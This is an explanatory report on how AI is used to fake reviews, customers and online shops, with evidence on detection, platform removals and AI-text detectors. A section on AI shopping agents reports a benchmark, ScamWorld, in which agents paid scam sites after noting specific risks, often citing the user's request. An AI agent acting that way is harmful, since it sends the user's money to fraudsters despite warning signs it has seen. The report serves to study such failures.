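Panda Security's *How Scammers Use AI to Build Fake Websites* summarises an Associated Press investigation that found similar invented owners, including twin sisters and a widowed mother. Scammers sold cheap imports under the name of one real shop, whose owner received bad reviews from people who had never bought from her.

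The detailed reports of AI-generated customers and experts mostly involve larger businesses selling supplements and medicines. 404 Media's *Inside an AI TikTok Shop Slop Factory That Shills Supplements* covers a lawsuit that Humann, a supplement company, brought in February 2026 against Ambrosia Brands, the company behind the competing brand Rosabella. Humann alleges that Ambrosia directed and influenced the creation of hundreds of TikTok videos, many with invented doctors. Ambrosia replies that Humann has not shown that Ambrosia induced or contributed to the actions of independent creators.

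The creators earned commission on sales. One explained on YouTube how he had made a video that he said earned him $67,420. He altered a script taken from another account and used AI for the speakers and their voices. A job advert linked to Rosabella asked for an editor to make ten AI videos a day from preset scripts. At that rate, each video takes a skilled person a little under an hour, which is less work than filming an actor but far more than generating a written review.

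Techdirt's *The New York Times Got Played By A Telehealth Scam* discusses Medvi, an American company that sells weight-loss drugs online. Its founder started it in two months with $20,000 and more than a dozen AI tools, and it had $401 million in sales in 2025. Its early website showed other people's before-and-after photographs with the faces changed. Later the site showed different people with the same names and weight loss. AI also wrote the company's software and handled customer service, but an outside partner supplied the doctors, pharmacies and shipping. Although Medvi is far too big to count as small-scale fraud, it shows that an operator can automate the advertising and still depend on other people to deliver the product.

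A New York Times investigation examined hundreds of adverts with AI-generated doctors and wellness influencers, many aimed at older women, according to EMARKETER's *AI doctor fakes and phony wellness influencers fuel health scam ads*. McEvoy (2026) adds in *The Council for Responsible Nutrition Responds to NYT's AI Wellness Influencer Investigation* that the avatars had counterfeit credentials and staged offices.

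There is little evidence of AI-generated customer testimonials in small frauds. The closest examples come from Media Matters, an American media watchdog, which found TikTok accounts selling a bloating remedy with testimonials from people who appeared to be AI-generated. In 2021 it had reported a cruder version, in which sellers edited weight-loss products into real people's videos and used stock photographs of doctors. In the UK, the Advertising Standards Authority received 2,589 reports of possible scam adverts in 2025. Its *A year in scams* describes growing use of AI images and deepfake video, but mainly in fake celebrity endorsements for cryptocurrency and other investments.

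An AI-generated review may describe a real person's experience, but a synthetic customer is an avatar with no experience to describe. An official at the National Advertising Division, the US advertising industry's self-regulator, made this point in MediaPost's *As Fake AI Influencers Grow, NAD Takes Notice* (2026). An advertiser could have an avatar read a real buyer's words, but viewers would still be wrong about who was speaking. New York has regulated the use of such figures in advertising since 9 June 2026. *Digital Replicas, Synthetic Performers, and Advertising Law* (Protzmann, 2026) distinguishes a "synthetic performer", who resembles no identifiable person, from a "digital replica" of someone real.

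### Replying to customers

Some fake shops answer their customers. Bever found sellers replying to comments and reviews to keep up the appearance of a real business, and Scamwise describes shops with a live chat window. Neither source establishes whether a person or a program writes the replies. Language models can clearly write them, and patient, fluent replies could help sellers put off refunds. But the rising refund offers that Heather Harris received for her blouses could have come from a short list of stock messages.

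### Visitors, payment and removal

According to Trend Micro's account of online fraud, the main difficulty is getting victims to visit a fake site, since creating one is easier. The operators Bever studied bought Facebook and TikTok adverts, which let them show a product to the people most likely to want it. AI can write and illustrate those adverts, but the operator still has to pay for them. Malwarebytes' *Criminals are using AI website builders to clone major brands* (2026) reports that criminals copied the security company's own website with an AI tool from Vercel, but that a copied site still needs a domain name and has to draw victims through search, social media or spam.

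Synthetic video is a partial exception, because platforms may show an entertaining clip to many people for free. The seven accounts Which? found had an audience that a new shop would otherwise have to pay to reach. Views don't necessarily lead to sales, though, and Rosabella also relied on paid creators. Its founder said it had paid them more than $400,000 in one month.

An operator also has to get paid. AI can add a form that collects card numbers, but the person behind the UPS page still had to use or sell the stolen details. A shop that charges customers openly needs a payment processor that will accept it and not drop it later. ScamWatchHQ, a website that compiles other people's research, describes networks in which a core team provides servers, templates and payment processing while others run the individual shops. One such network, BogusBazaar, has processed over a million orders since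 2021, so criminals had ways to take payments before ChatGPT existed.

The money then has to reach an account that does not lead back to the fraudster. SecurityBrief UK, summarising Gen's findings for the first half of 2026, reports that criminals used social media offers of quick cash to recruit the owners of verified bank accounts. AI could write these offers, but the criminals still needed real people who had already passed the bank's checks to accept them.

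AI is less help in keeping a site online. Netcraft reports a median takedown time of 33 minutes, although that probably reflects phishing pages, where the deception is plain. The operator of a ghost store that ships something can argue that it is a legitimate business. If the store uses a free address from an AI builder, the company that runs the builder can delete the site. The operator can buy a new address instead, but Scamwise treats a recently registered domain as one of its strongest warning signs. AI can't change the registration date, whatever founding year it writes on the home page. One operator in Bever's study avoided this problem by running a shop on part of an older website.

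Large groups cope with shop removals by running many shops. ThaiCERT's *DoppelCart Fake Online Store Network Uses More Than 119,000 Domains*, a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, describes a network that stole card details through fake stores. At an assumed $1 per address, the network would have spent more than $119,000 on addresses alone. AI makes it cheaper to fill each replacement shop, but a small operator still has to pay for a new address and find customers again.

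## Can buyers spot the fakes, and do the fakes change what they buy?

A fraudster can have a language model write a thousand reviews for less than $20, but the reviews are useful only if shoppers believe them and buy more. Shoppers are very poor at telling fake reviews from genuine ones by reading them, and fake reviews raise sales, at least for a while. The gain seems to come mainly from higher ratings and more reviews. There is little evidence that better prose adds much.

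### Fifty reviews, half of them fake

Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, tested 288 UK adults, a sample meant to reflect the population by age, sex and ethnicity. Each person saw the same 50 reviews of home and kitchen products, one at a time and in random order, alongside product details. Amazon customers wrote half of the reviews, and OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rest. Participants had to imagine working in Amazon's quality assurance department, mark each review "real" or "fake", and rate their confidence.

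The test counted reviews written by AI as fake and reviews written by people as real. The researchers assumed the Amazon reviews were authentic, although some could have come from paid recruits like those He and colleagues studied. The test therefore shows whether people can recognise AI writing, which is a narrower skill than recognising a dishonest review.

The fakes were well made. The researchers analysed the length, slang, punctuation and spelling of genuine Amazon reviews, then used what they found to write instructions for the model. They told it to vary the length, keep the tone casual, hint at memories of using the product and make about five mistakes in every ten reviews. A fraudster could copy these instructions in a minute, but many probably wouldn't.

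Participants correctly identified whether a customer or AI had written a review 50.8% of the time, and random guessing would have given 50%. They believed 65.8% of the customers' reviews and 64.2% of the AI-generated ones, so whether they believed a review was almost unrelated to who wrote it.

Few participants seemed to have a talent for spotting fakes, either. Individual scores had a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points, and guessing on 50 reviews would alone produce about 7. Experience with language models made no difference, and younger people did only slightly better. Participants' average confidence was 67%, well above their actual accuracy, and the more confident ones were no more accurate. Accuracy rose slightly during the session but levelled off at around 51.5% after the 35th review. Participants got no feedback on their answers, so they had little to learn from.

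### What the score means outside the test

The 50.8% figure applies when half the reviews are fake. If the share is *p* instead, and people's accuracy on real and fake reviews stays the same, their overall accuracy in percent is 65.8 × (1 − *p*) + 35.8 × *p*. The table shows the result for three illustrative shares.

| Share of reviews that are fake | Shopper's accuracy | Accuracy of someone who believes every review | Share of the reviews she rejects that are fake |
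|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 62.8% | 90% | 10.4% |
| 30% | 56.8% | 70% | 31.0% |
| 50% | 50.8% | 50% | 51.1% |

When there are fewer fakes, the shopper's accuracy rises even though she is no better at spotting them. The last column is more useful because it shows what share of the reviews she rejects are fake. If one review in ten is fake, that share is also about one in ten, which is what she would get by rejecting reviews at random.

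A real shopping page differs from the test in ways that could make fakes easier or harder to spot. A shopper can see how many reviews there are, when they were posted and, on some sites, what else the reviewer has praised. Anyone who looked at the other reviews by "Lance Smith" would have doubted him. But she is usually thinking about the product, and nobody has told her to expect fakes. According to the commentary described in Temple University's *Can online reviews be trusted* (2026), reviews still have value, but consumers, platforms and businesses need to evaluate them in more sophisticated ways.

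### Praise looks more suspicious than complaint

Participants tended to doubt glowing reviews, whether genuine or fake. As star ratings rose, they recognised genuine reviews less often (a correlation of −0.72, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship) and caught fakes more often (0.75). Meng and colleagues call this a "scepticism bias". It leaves people especially likely to believe fake negative reviews, and it hurts honest sellers with happy customers.

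Distrusting high ratings probably lowered people's scores in this test. The AI's reviews averaged 3.9 stars and the customers' 4.4, so people who distrusted high ratings often rejected genuine reviews. Sellers who buy fake praise usually want five stars, and shoppers might catch more of those fakes but also reject more genuine five-star reviews. The test used only 25 fakes, all from one model and one set of instructions, so a difference in ratings like this can shift the result.

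Other research found the same weakness with different methods. Dezhi Yin of the University of South Florida and two co-authors ran five experiments between 2018 and 2023, the earliest well before ChatGPT, in which people sorted reviews into real and fake. Participants tended to assume that a review was truthful unless they had strong evidence against it, which psychologists call truth bias (University of South Florida, 2025). According to ConsumerAffairs' *Why do consumers fall for fake online reviews*, the bias was stronger for negative reviews.

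The findings of "truth bias" and "scepticism bias" are compatible, because people believe most reviews but direct most of their doubt at positive ones. A malicious seller could therefore do well by posting fake negative reviews of a competitor. Yin also doubts that platforms can rely on readers to report fakes, since readers believe too many of them.

### Language models as judges

Meng and colleagues gave the same 50 reviews to seven leading language models of early 2025, running each model three times. Accuracy ranged from the mid-30s to 50%. Most of the models classified nearly every review as real, and together they detected about 9% of the fakes, compared with 36% for people. Grok-3 never marked a review as fake, and o1, which had written the fakes, identified a fake once in 75 attempts.

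The models also tended to treat long, detailed reviews as genuine, which helped them recognize real reviews but misled them about wordy fakes. Length is a poor clue because a fraudster can easily make a review longer.

These results apply to general-purpose chatbots given one plain instruction, and all seven models are now old. The results don't cover software trained specifically to recognise AI text, and the paper cites earlier work in which a trained model did well at detecting fake reviews.

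### Do fake reviews sell anything?

People can believe a review without buying because of it. In *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare*, Akesson, Hahn and colleagues (2023) tested whether fake reviews affect which products people choose, using an online experiment with about 10,000 people in the UK. Participants browsed an imitation of Amazon and chose one of five products at the same price. One product was worse than the others, one was better and three were average. Participants randomly assigned to see fake positive reviews for the worst product were more likely to choose it.

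When a bad product's page had fake reviews, the purchase was worth an estimated 12 cents or so less to the buyer for every dollar spent. This figure does not apply to online shopping in general. A short lesson about fake reviews reduced the loss by 44%, and people who already distrusted reviews also lost less. General wariness therefore seems to help, even though people do little better than chance when asked to pick out individual fakes.

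A study by He and colleagues examined real sales by Amazon sellers who recruited reviewers on Facebook. The sellers' average ratings and sales ranks improved significantly when they did this, but the effect disappeared after about a month. Once they stopped buying reviews, their ratings fell and one-star reviews made up a larger share of the total. The researchers concluded that it was mostly sellers of low-quality products who bought fake reviews, and that customers were worse off for trusting the reviews.

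Some of the improvement in sales rank comes from the recruited reviewers' own orders, and sellers may also advertise or cut prices at the same time, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Neither problem would explain why one-star reviews piled up afterwards, and the obvious explanation is disappointed customers.

In an article published by the American Association for Physician Leadership, the researchers reported that Amazon deleted around 40% of the fake reviews, but on average more than 100 days after they appeared. By then the month of higher sales was long over.

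Fake reviews can hurt honest sellers even when nobody buys the product they promote. UCLA Anderson Review describes research on how fake reviews distort a market by misleading shoppers and by making them suspicious of ratings generally. The British experiment on judging reviews shows how that suspicion might work, since participants rejected a third of the genuine reviews. Such doubts could hurt a new shop with 20 happy customers, because it has little besides their reviews to show strangers.

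### Stars, numbers and prose

A purchased review gives shoppers text to read, adds to the review count and usually raises the average rating. Generative AI can improve the text, so it matters how much of the review's effect on sales comes from the text.

The cleanest evidence is about star ratings. *Reviews, Reputation, and Revenue* matched restaurants' Yelp ratings with revenue records from Washington State. Yelp rounded each average to the nearest half-star, so a restaurant averaging 3.74 displayed 3.5 stars and one averaging 3.76 displayed 4. Two such restaurants have almost the same reviews and probably serve food of similar quality, so a difference in revenue at the threshold likely comes from the displayed stars. One extra star raised revenue by 5% to 9%. Independent restaurants drove the effect, and ratings made no difference to chains, whose reputations customers already know.

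For an independent restaurant that takes in $500,000 a year, an extra half-star would be worth $12,500 to $22,500 in annual revenue if the effect is proportional. A restaurant with 40 reviews averaging 3.7 needs an average of 3.75 to display 4 stars, and two fake five-star reviews are enough to get it there. The owner could write them by hand in ten minutes. Yelp's filters might remove them, and most restaurants are further from a threshold, but the example shows why the effort of writing fake reviews can matter little.

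There is also evidence that the number of reviews matters apart from their star ratings. *Review Manipulation and Filtering on Digital Platforms* (Gu, Cao and Fang, 2026) found that manipulated reviews on Apple's App Store improved an app's sales ranking within a week, even when the reviews were negative. Negative reviews can hardly have persuaded anyone to download the app, but they may have made it look more popular or more visible. If so, a fraudster with many accounts could benefit without writing convincing reviews. However, apps are cheap to try, so a bad review may put off fewer people than it would for a $500 repair.

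None of these studies keeps the ratings and number of reviews constant while varying whether a person or a model wrote the text, so none isolates the value of better prose. So far, the evidence supports only the claim that ratings and the number of reviews affect sales, and that AI text is good enough to pass as human. Human-written fakes were already good enough to raise sales in 2019 and 2020, when He and colleagues monitored the Facebook groups. If AI makes fake reviews more profitable, it is probably because sellers can post more of them, provided they can find the accounts to post from.

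Nearly all this evidence is about sellers with real products on platforms that calculate the rating. It may not apply to a fake shop that displays 4.8 stars on its own website. Heather Harris checked the reviews only after she had paid for her blouses, so a fake shop's reviews may not bring in its customers.

### When fake praise backfires

Scripps News' *Why fake positive reviews may hurt businesses more than help* (2026) reported a George Mason University study that seems to point the other way. The study suggests that businesses using fake positive reviews can damage their reputation and lose consumers' trust. It examined what happens when Yelp suspects a business of manipulating its reviews and puts a prominent "Consumer Alert" banner on its page, usually for about 90 days. In an August notice, George Mason University described work by accounting professor Yi Cao on how much it hurts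 a business to get caught manipulating its reputation on a platform like Yelp, and wrote that the answer "isn't pretty".

The study measures how much businesses lose when a Yelp banner tells shoppers about their fake reviews, so those shoppers do not have to spot the fakes themselves. It does not show that fake reviews lose money on average, because it provides little evidence about the many businesses with fake reviews that never get a banner. The businesses Yelp chooses to flag are also presumably the clumsier ones more often.

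Together, these results suggest that fake reviews raise sales while shoppers believe them. Afterwards the seller may suffer, either because disappointed customers leave bad reviews, as on Amazon, or because the platform exposes the deception, as on Yelp. Both penalties take time, and they hurt most if the business has to keep its name.

A restaurant with a lease and regular customers could easily lose more than it gained, but a ghost store that closes and reopens under a new name might avoid the penalty entirely. Premium Home Service allegedly had thousands of listings, so a warning on one of them would have done it little harm. The penalty is therefore weakest against the operators that rely most on fake credibility.

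### When a chatbot does the shopping

Some shoppers now ask a chatbot where to buy something, or let an AI agent (a program that can browse and click on its own) place the order. CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* warned before Black Friday 2026 that AI bots were steering shoppers towards shops created by scammers. Podqi, which sells brand protection, tested chatbots and found that over 18% of their answers pointed to fraudulent or invalid sites.

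The 18% figure combines "invalid" results, such as dead links, with "fraudulent" ones, so the share of answers leading to fraud could be well below 18%. Podqi also benefits if brands worry about impostors. Even so, the test covers an important step, since a chatbot's recommendation can send a fake shop visitors it would otherwise have to pay for.

ScamWorld, the test environment that Wu and colleagues built, covers the next step. Each test starts with the agent already on a website and a request from an imaginary user, such as buying a product or booking a rental. The agent sees screenshots, the web address and a list of the page's elements, and it can click, type, scroll or stop and send the user a message. The researchers ran six models on the 363 rebuilt scam sites and on 53 legitimate ones, and they have released the environment for others to use. Most of the researchers work at universities.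 One works at Amazon, but the paper describes the research as unrelated to that job.

An agent counted as deceived if it took the final step, such as making the payment, whatever it told the user. On the scam sites, agents were deceived in 11% of attempts with GPT-5.6 Luna, 18% with both Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.8 Flash, 23% with Kimi K3, 26% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 35% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Several of these are their makers' smaller, cheaper models, so stronger models might do better. All six completed at least 94% of the tasks on legitimate sites, so the models that were deceived least often were not simply refusing to buy things.

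Shops that would never deliver fooled the agents in 31% of attempts, more often than most other frauds. Agents paid in 28% of the scams that asked for payment but gave away passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet in only 2% of the scams that asked for those. About half of the sites deceived none of the models, and the hardest fifth accounted for two-thirds of the failures. The hardest sites looked like ordinary shops or services, had a plausible web address and asked for an ordinary payment, as a competent fake shop would.

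Fake reviews, trust badges and team pages did not seem to be what fooled the agents. When the researchers removed them from some sites, the agents were deceived 5 percentage points more often, though the difference could be chance. When asked why a site was suspicious, the models pointed to the fake reviews on most sites that had them, but could name the actual fraud on only a third to a half of the sites. The fake signals were an unusually reliable clue in this test because some of them appeared only on scam sites. Outside the test, legitimate shops also have badges and glowing reviews.

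The agents' main problem was failing to act on what they knew. When the researchers asked directly whether a site was a scam, the models identified 97% of the scam sites, including 95% of those that had deceived them. In 220 of the 492 failures, the agent had noted a specific risk before paying. One agent questioned a $150 deposit to a private landlord and then sent it, although the site stated that the deposit would not count towards the rent. Agents often gave the user's request as their reason for going ahead.

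In tests with three of the models, a one-sentence warning to check for scams before paying or sharing details cut deception on payment tasks from 34% to 2%, and lowered task completion on legitimate sites by 3 percentage points. Telling the same models that the payments were real and irreversible changed almost nothing. Human shoppers may be harder to help, but a little instruction also reduced the damage in the British experiment.

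ScamWorld probably makes fraud easier to spot than it is in real life, because the researchers added warning signs to sites that lacked them. ScamWorld did not test people on the same sites, so its results cannot show whether an agent shops more safely than its owner. Much of the best evidence against a fake shop is on other websites, such as a company register or an independent review site. When the researchers let two of the models check other sites, neither did so in 100 attempts.

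## How many online reviews are fake, and how many of those did AI write?

A review can be fake, AI-generated, both or neither. Platforms and detection companies publish figures for fake reviews and for AI-generated reviews, but they don't measure how many are both, so their figures don't show how many fake reviews AI wrote.

In December 2024, the Malaysian newspaper The Star reported on a study of 73 million reviews of home, legal and medical services (*The Internet is rife with fake reviews. Will AI make it worse?*). The Transparency Company, which makes software that detects fake reviews, ran the study and judged nearly 14% of the reviews, or about 10 million, likely to be fake. It was also highly confident that AI had wholly or partly written 2.3 million reviews, about 3% of the total. On these figures, AI wrote between 0% and about 23% of the fakes, depending on how many of the AI-written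 reviews came from honest customers who, for example, wanted help with their English.

### What the platforms remove

Five large platforms publish a removal count, the number of reviews they say they blocked or deleted. *New ways we're protecting businesses on Maps* (Samantaray, 2026) gives Google's count for 2025, and Google's *New ways AI helps keep business information trustworthy* gives its count for 2024. Amazon's *Trustworthy Shopping Experience Report* (2026), Trustpilot's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) and a February 2026 release from Yelp also cover 2025. Tripadvisor (2025) reports every two years, so its latest figures are for 2024.

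| Platform | 2024 | 2025 | What the platform counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Maps | Over 240 million | Over 292 million | Reviews that broke any of its policies |
| Amazon | Over 275 million | "Hundreds of millions" | Suspected fakes, blocked before they appeared |
| Trustpilot | 4.5 million | 7.8 million | Reviews removed as fake |
| Tripadvisor | 2.7 million | No report for this year | Fraudulent submissions |
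| Yelp | About 0.6 million (3% of 21 million) | About 2.4 million (11% of 22 million) | Reviews its staff removed, and all reviews from accounts it closed |

Google published over a billion reviews in 2025, so it blocked or removed a little over a fifth of what people submitted. Its count is the least specific, because a review can break Google's policies without being fake. In 2020, Google changed its systems to block racist reviews linked to Covid-19, according to its *A look at how we tackle fake and fraudulent contributed content*, and some of those reviews may have come from real customers.

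Amazon blocked 275 million suspected fake reviews in 2024, but it doesn't say how many reviews people submitted, so the share it blocked is unknown. Its figure for 2025 is too vague to show whether the number rose or fell.

Tripadvisor gives the most detail. The 2.7 million fakes it found were just under 9% of the 31.1 million reviews submitted in 2024. "Boosting", in which owners, employees or others connected with a business praise it, made up 54% of the fakes. NBC DFW's *Here's how many fake reviews Tripadvisor found on its website in 2024* reports that only 4.8% were paid reviews, the kind that brokers supply. That is about 130,000 reviews. Tripadvisor has investigators who pose as brokers to find professionals, but it may still be worse at catching them than at catching people connected with a business.

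Yelp's count includes many reviews that have little to do with fake praise. In the United States, it removed over 193,700 reviews that users had reported, and only a quarter of those failed to reflect a first-hand experience. It also removed more than 80,000 reviews from the pages of businesses that had suddenly drawn public attention, most of them after a social media post went viral. Reviews by angry strangers who never visited a restaurant are fake, but nobody hired those people to write them, and the restaurant doesn't benefit.

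### Why the counts rise

Google removed 55 million reviews in 2020, 115 million in 2022 and 292 million in 2025. A platform's removal count can rise because people submit more reviews, a larger share of them are fake, the platform catches a larger share of the fakes, it removes more honest reviews by mistake, or it decides to treat more kinds of review as fake. The more than fivefold increase therefore doesn't show that there are five times as many fakes.

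These causes are hard to separate in Trustpilot's figures. The company removed 11% of reviews submitted in 2025, up from 7% in 2024. Dividing the number of removals each year by that year's percentage gives roughly 64 million submissions in 2024 and 71 million in 2025. At the 2024 rate, Trustpilot would have removed about 5 million reviews in 2025, so growth in submissions explains only about half a million of the 3.3 million increase in removals.

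The rest of the rise could come from more fakes, better detection or both, and Trustpilot reports both. It said in its results statement that it and the wider industry were seeing more fake reviews. It also introduced new AI detection models in 2025, and its software found 91% of the fakes it removed. Trustpilot's earlier reports put that share at about 82%, according to *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (Lerman, Rigbi and Dover, 2026). Better detection alone could explain the whole rise. If 14% of submissions were fake in both years (an invented figure), a system that caught half of them in 2024 would remove 7% of all reviews, and one that caught 79% in 2025 would remove 11%.

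A wider definition helps explain the increase at Tripadvisor, which detected more than twice as many fakes in 2024 as in 2022. Becky Foley, its head of trust and safety, told CNBC that the number of fakes on the site had not doubled. People submitted more reviews, detection improved, and the company took a harder line on incentivised reviews, such as those from relatives of employees who earn a bonus when a review names them. Tripadvisor linked 360,000 of the reviews it removed to such staff schemes.

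Yelp's staff removed 3% of reviews in 2024, according to the company's report for that year, and 11% in 2025. The increase doesn't necessarily mean that fake reviews surged, because Yelp also closed over 1.3 million accounts in 2025, 138% more than the year before, and closing an account deletes its reviews. Yelp linked more than 889,800 of the closed accounts to scams involving fake airline phone support, whose operators wanted travellers to call a number and may not have cared about any business's rating.

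Other removal counts have fallen. Google restricted over 900,000 accounts in 2024 and over 782,000 in 2025, even though it blocked more reviews. It removed or blocked 20 million business profiles in 2022, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Maps Blocked 20% More Fake Reviews In 2022* (2023), and about 13 million in 2025. These declines may not mean that fraud on Google Maps is shrinking. The same article notes that Google's yearly figures aren't perfectly comparable, because the company has changed what it reports.

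### Estimates from outside the platforms

Without the platforms' account data, researchers have to estimate what share of the reviews still on display are fake. The most careful attempt is Alma Economics' *Fake Online Reviews Research* (2023), done for the British government. It used 2.1 million reviews from nine e-commerce platforms popular in the UK, and estimated that 11% to 15% of reviews of consumer electronics, home and kitchen goods, and sports and outdoor goods were fake.

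Alma Economics trained a model on the Amazon products whose sellers He and colleagues had found buying reviews through Facebook groups. It linked any two products that shared at least one reviewer. Recruited reviewers write about many products, so products with paid reviews end up closely connected. The most useful predictor was whether the products linked to a given product were also linked to each other. Measures of the wording and sentiment of reviews did not improve the model's predictions, so the researchers dropped them.

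The training data recorded which products had bought reviews, but those products also get genuine ones. If the model treated all of a product's reviews alike, the estimate is too high. The estimate also depends on fakes on other platforms resembling those on Amazon in 2019 and 2020. Alma Economics published it only five months after ChatGPT's release, when people had probably written nearly all of the fakes, so it is a good baseline for the share of fakes before AI but a poor guide to AI's effect.

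Most estimates of how many reviews are AI-generated come from companies that sell detection software. These companies have a commercial interest in high estimates.

Spero (2025), in *Three percent of front-page Amazon reviews are now AI-generated*, reports that Pangram collected 30,000 reviews from the front pages of 500 Amazon best-sellers in ten categories. Pangram's own detector classed 909 of them, or 3%, as AI-generated with high confidence. These reviews are not a random sample of Amazon's reviews, but they are the ones shoppers are most likely to read.

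About 93% of the AI-generated reviews carried Amazon's "Verified Purchase" badge. Spero concludes that the badge is no longer reliable, but the reviewers may be ordinary buyers who asked a chatbot for help with the wording, or recruits who were refunded for their purchases, like those in the Facebook groups. We can't tell from the figure which is more common, but it suggests that few of the reviews came from fraudsters using a chatbot and accounts that had bought nothing.

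AI-generated reviews were also more positive. Of those Pangram found, 74% gave five stars, compared with 59% of the human-written ones. Sellers may be using AI to praise their own products, or satisfied customers may be more inclined to use it. Including the AI-generated reviews raised the share of five-star reviews in the whole sample by only half a percentage point, to about 59.5%. The effect could still be large for a few products if the AI-generated reviews were concentrated there.

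Another detection company, Originality.ai, has tracked AI-generated Google reviews over several years. *Risks & Benefits of LLMs & GenAI for Platform Integrity, Healthcare Diagnostics* (2025) cites its data as showing that their share rose by 3,333% between 2019 and 2025, with the 2025 figure projected. That would make the 2025 share about 34 times the 2019 share, so it depends heavily on the starting figure. A 2019 share of 0.3% would mean about 10% in 2025, while 0.6% would mean about 21%.

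In 2019, three years before ChatGPT, few people had a tool that could write a usable review, so most of the reviews a detector flags from that year are probably false positives. A slightly more cautious detector would flag fewer of them, which would make the percentage rise much larger even if the detector found the same share in 2025. The increase is probably real, because a constant error rate can't make the share rise. The share rises sharply from 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release.

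DoubleVerify's 2024 work on malicious apps, which Lazzaro reported, is useful mainly as history. The company counted suspicious reviews and the apps that had them, so its figures don't show what share of all reviews were suspicious.

### Where "30% of reviews are fake" comes from

News stories and marketing pages often repeat a much higher estimate of 30%, a figure much older than generative AI. News4JAX's *Experts say 30% of reviews are fake* (September 2025) says in its text that 30% "may be" fake, but the headline leaves out the doubt.

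The estimate that about a third of online reviews are fake goes back at least to 2012 and Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois at Chicago who studied fake reviews. The Christian Science Monitor's *Is that online review a fake?* reported his estimate as about 30%, and Big Think's *Online Book Reviews Prove to be Unreliable* quotes it as "about one-third." Neither article describes a sample or method behind the number.

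The Christian Science Monitor reports that Liu was suspicious partly because about 80% of reviews gave four stars or more, though he thought most people write reviews only when they have something to criticise.

More recent data suggest that many people who leave positive reviews are real customers. Of the 13.8 million Trustpilot reviews that Lerman and colleagues collected from 2023 and 2024, 79% gave four or five stars, almost exactly the share that worried Liu. Verified reviewers, whom Trustpilot had linked to a confirmed purchase or experience, gave ratings about a full star higher on average than unverified reviewers. Businesses can invite customers to leave a verified review, and they may invite mainly the satisfied ones. That would inflate the ratings, but a review from a customer who was truly pleased is not fake.

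A second source for the 30% figure appeared in 2019, when the review-checking site Fakespot judged 30% of Amazon reviews to be "fake or unreliable". Retail Brew's *Entrepreneurs Are Waging a War on Fake Reviews* (2019) reported this alongside another company's estimate that nearly 40% of all online reviews were fake or unreliable. An unreliable review could just be one that Fakespot couldn't vouch for, but Retail Brew's subheading described the whole 40% as "just ads in a wig".

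Yelp reports that its software recommended about 70% of reviews in 2025. The other 30% are not all fake, since they include reviews that the software classified as too thin to be useful and reviews that customers deleted themselves.

The better-documented estimates of the share of reviews that are fake range from about 9% to 15%. They cover different sites and years, and all of them leave out fakes that nobody could detect. The true share could therefore be higher, but these estimates don't particularly support a figure of 30%.

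### How a detector learns to recognise AI text

An AI-text detector is usually a model trained on many texts labelled "human" or "AI". It adjusts itself until it can predict the labels, which it can do by using small differences that readers don't notice.

Schäfer, Mofreh and Steinebach (2026), in *Ghostwriters of the Marketplace*, built such a detector for reviews of local businesses. They started with Google reviews from before 2018, when hardly anyone could have used a language model to write one. They had AI models summarise the reviews in a sentence or two, then asked six language models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to write new reviews from the summaries. By varying the instructions and the tone, they produced 78,724 reviews. For about a third of these, they asked the model to add spelling and grammar mistakes to make the text seem more human.

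On average, the AI-generated reviews still contained 42 more distinct words and 21 more punctuation marks than the human ones. The researchers used 70% of the data to train RoBERTa, a small language model suited to classifying text, and set aside 15% for the final test.

They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision, the share of the detector's flags that are right, and recall, the share of AI texts that it catches. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so a detector needs high precision and high recall to score well. The detector scored 99.98% on the reviews set aside for testing. British shoppers, by contrast, did hardly better than chance with reviews that contained deliberate mistakes.

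The detector did far worse on RAID, a public benchmark of other kinds of human and AI text, scoring 41% on film reviews, 36% on news and 30% on Reddit posts. A detector that gave every text the same label would score about 33% on a test split evenly between human and AI texts, if the score is averaged over the two classes. Another of the researchers' detectors, trained on news articles, labelled every Google review AI-generated, including the human ones.

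Schäfer and colleagues also tested the detector on reviews from three models new to it, Grok 4, Qwen3 and Phi-4. It scored at least 99% on all three, even when the reviews were about health apps instead of local businesses. This suggests that a change of model matters less than a change in the kind of text. But these tests reused the same 50 sets of instructions, so the detector may have learned to recognise text written from those instructions. The texts in RAID came from other people's instructions, as a fraudster's reviews would.

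Short reviews are harder for the detector to judge because they contain less evidence. It scored 99.94% on Google reviews of 100 to 300 words by unfamiliar models and 99.37% on those of 20 to 100 words, which is about ten times further from a perfect score. The average review in Lerman and colleagues' Trustpilot data had 33 words, near the bottom of the shorter range.

More varied training data helps. A detector trained on the Google reviews and all three kinds of RAID text scored over 95% on each. A platform could regularly retrain its detector on the latest reviews, but it would need to know which were AI-generated. Getting those labels is harder for a platform than it was for the researchers, who generated their own AI reviews.

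### What a flag is worth

Even an accurate detector can be wrong about a large share of the reviews it flags if AI-generated reviews are rare. Suppose that 3% of reviews are AI-generated, and that a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones. Out of 10,000 reviews, it would flag 270 of the 300 AI-generated ones and 97 of the 9,700 human-written ones. That is 367 reviews, or 3.67% of the total, and about 26% of those flags would be wrong.

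If the false positive rate is only 0.1%, the detector wrongly flags about 10 human-written reviews, or about 3.5% of all the reviews it flags. The table shows how much the result also depends on the share of reviews that are AI-generated, with the detector catching 90% of those in every row.

| Share of reviews that are AI-generated | Wrong flags at a 1% false positive rate | Wrong flags at a 0.1% false positive rate |
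|---|---|---|
| 1% | 52% | 10% |
| 3% | 26% | 3.5% |
| 10% | 9% | 1% |

One reason to treat F1 scores with care is that they depend on the share of texts that are AI-generated. On a test in which half the texts are AI-generated, the detector with a 1% false positive rate has an F1 score of about 94%. Among real-world reviews, of which 3% are AI-generated, its score falls to about 81% because its precision is lower.

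The same arithmetic applies to estimates of how common AI-generated reviews are. Pangram flagged 3.03% of its Amazon sample. If its detector catches 90% of AI text and never flags human text, the true share is about 3.4%. With the same catch rate and a 1% false positive rate, it is about 2.3%. At a 3% false positive rate, almost all the flags could be mistakes and the true share could be close to zero. Spero's post doesn't give the detector's error rates, so readers can't make this correction.

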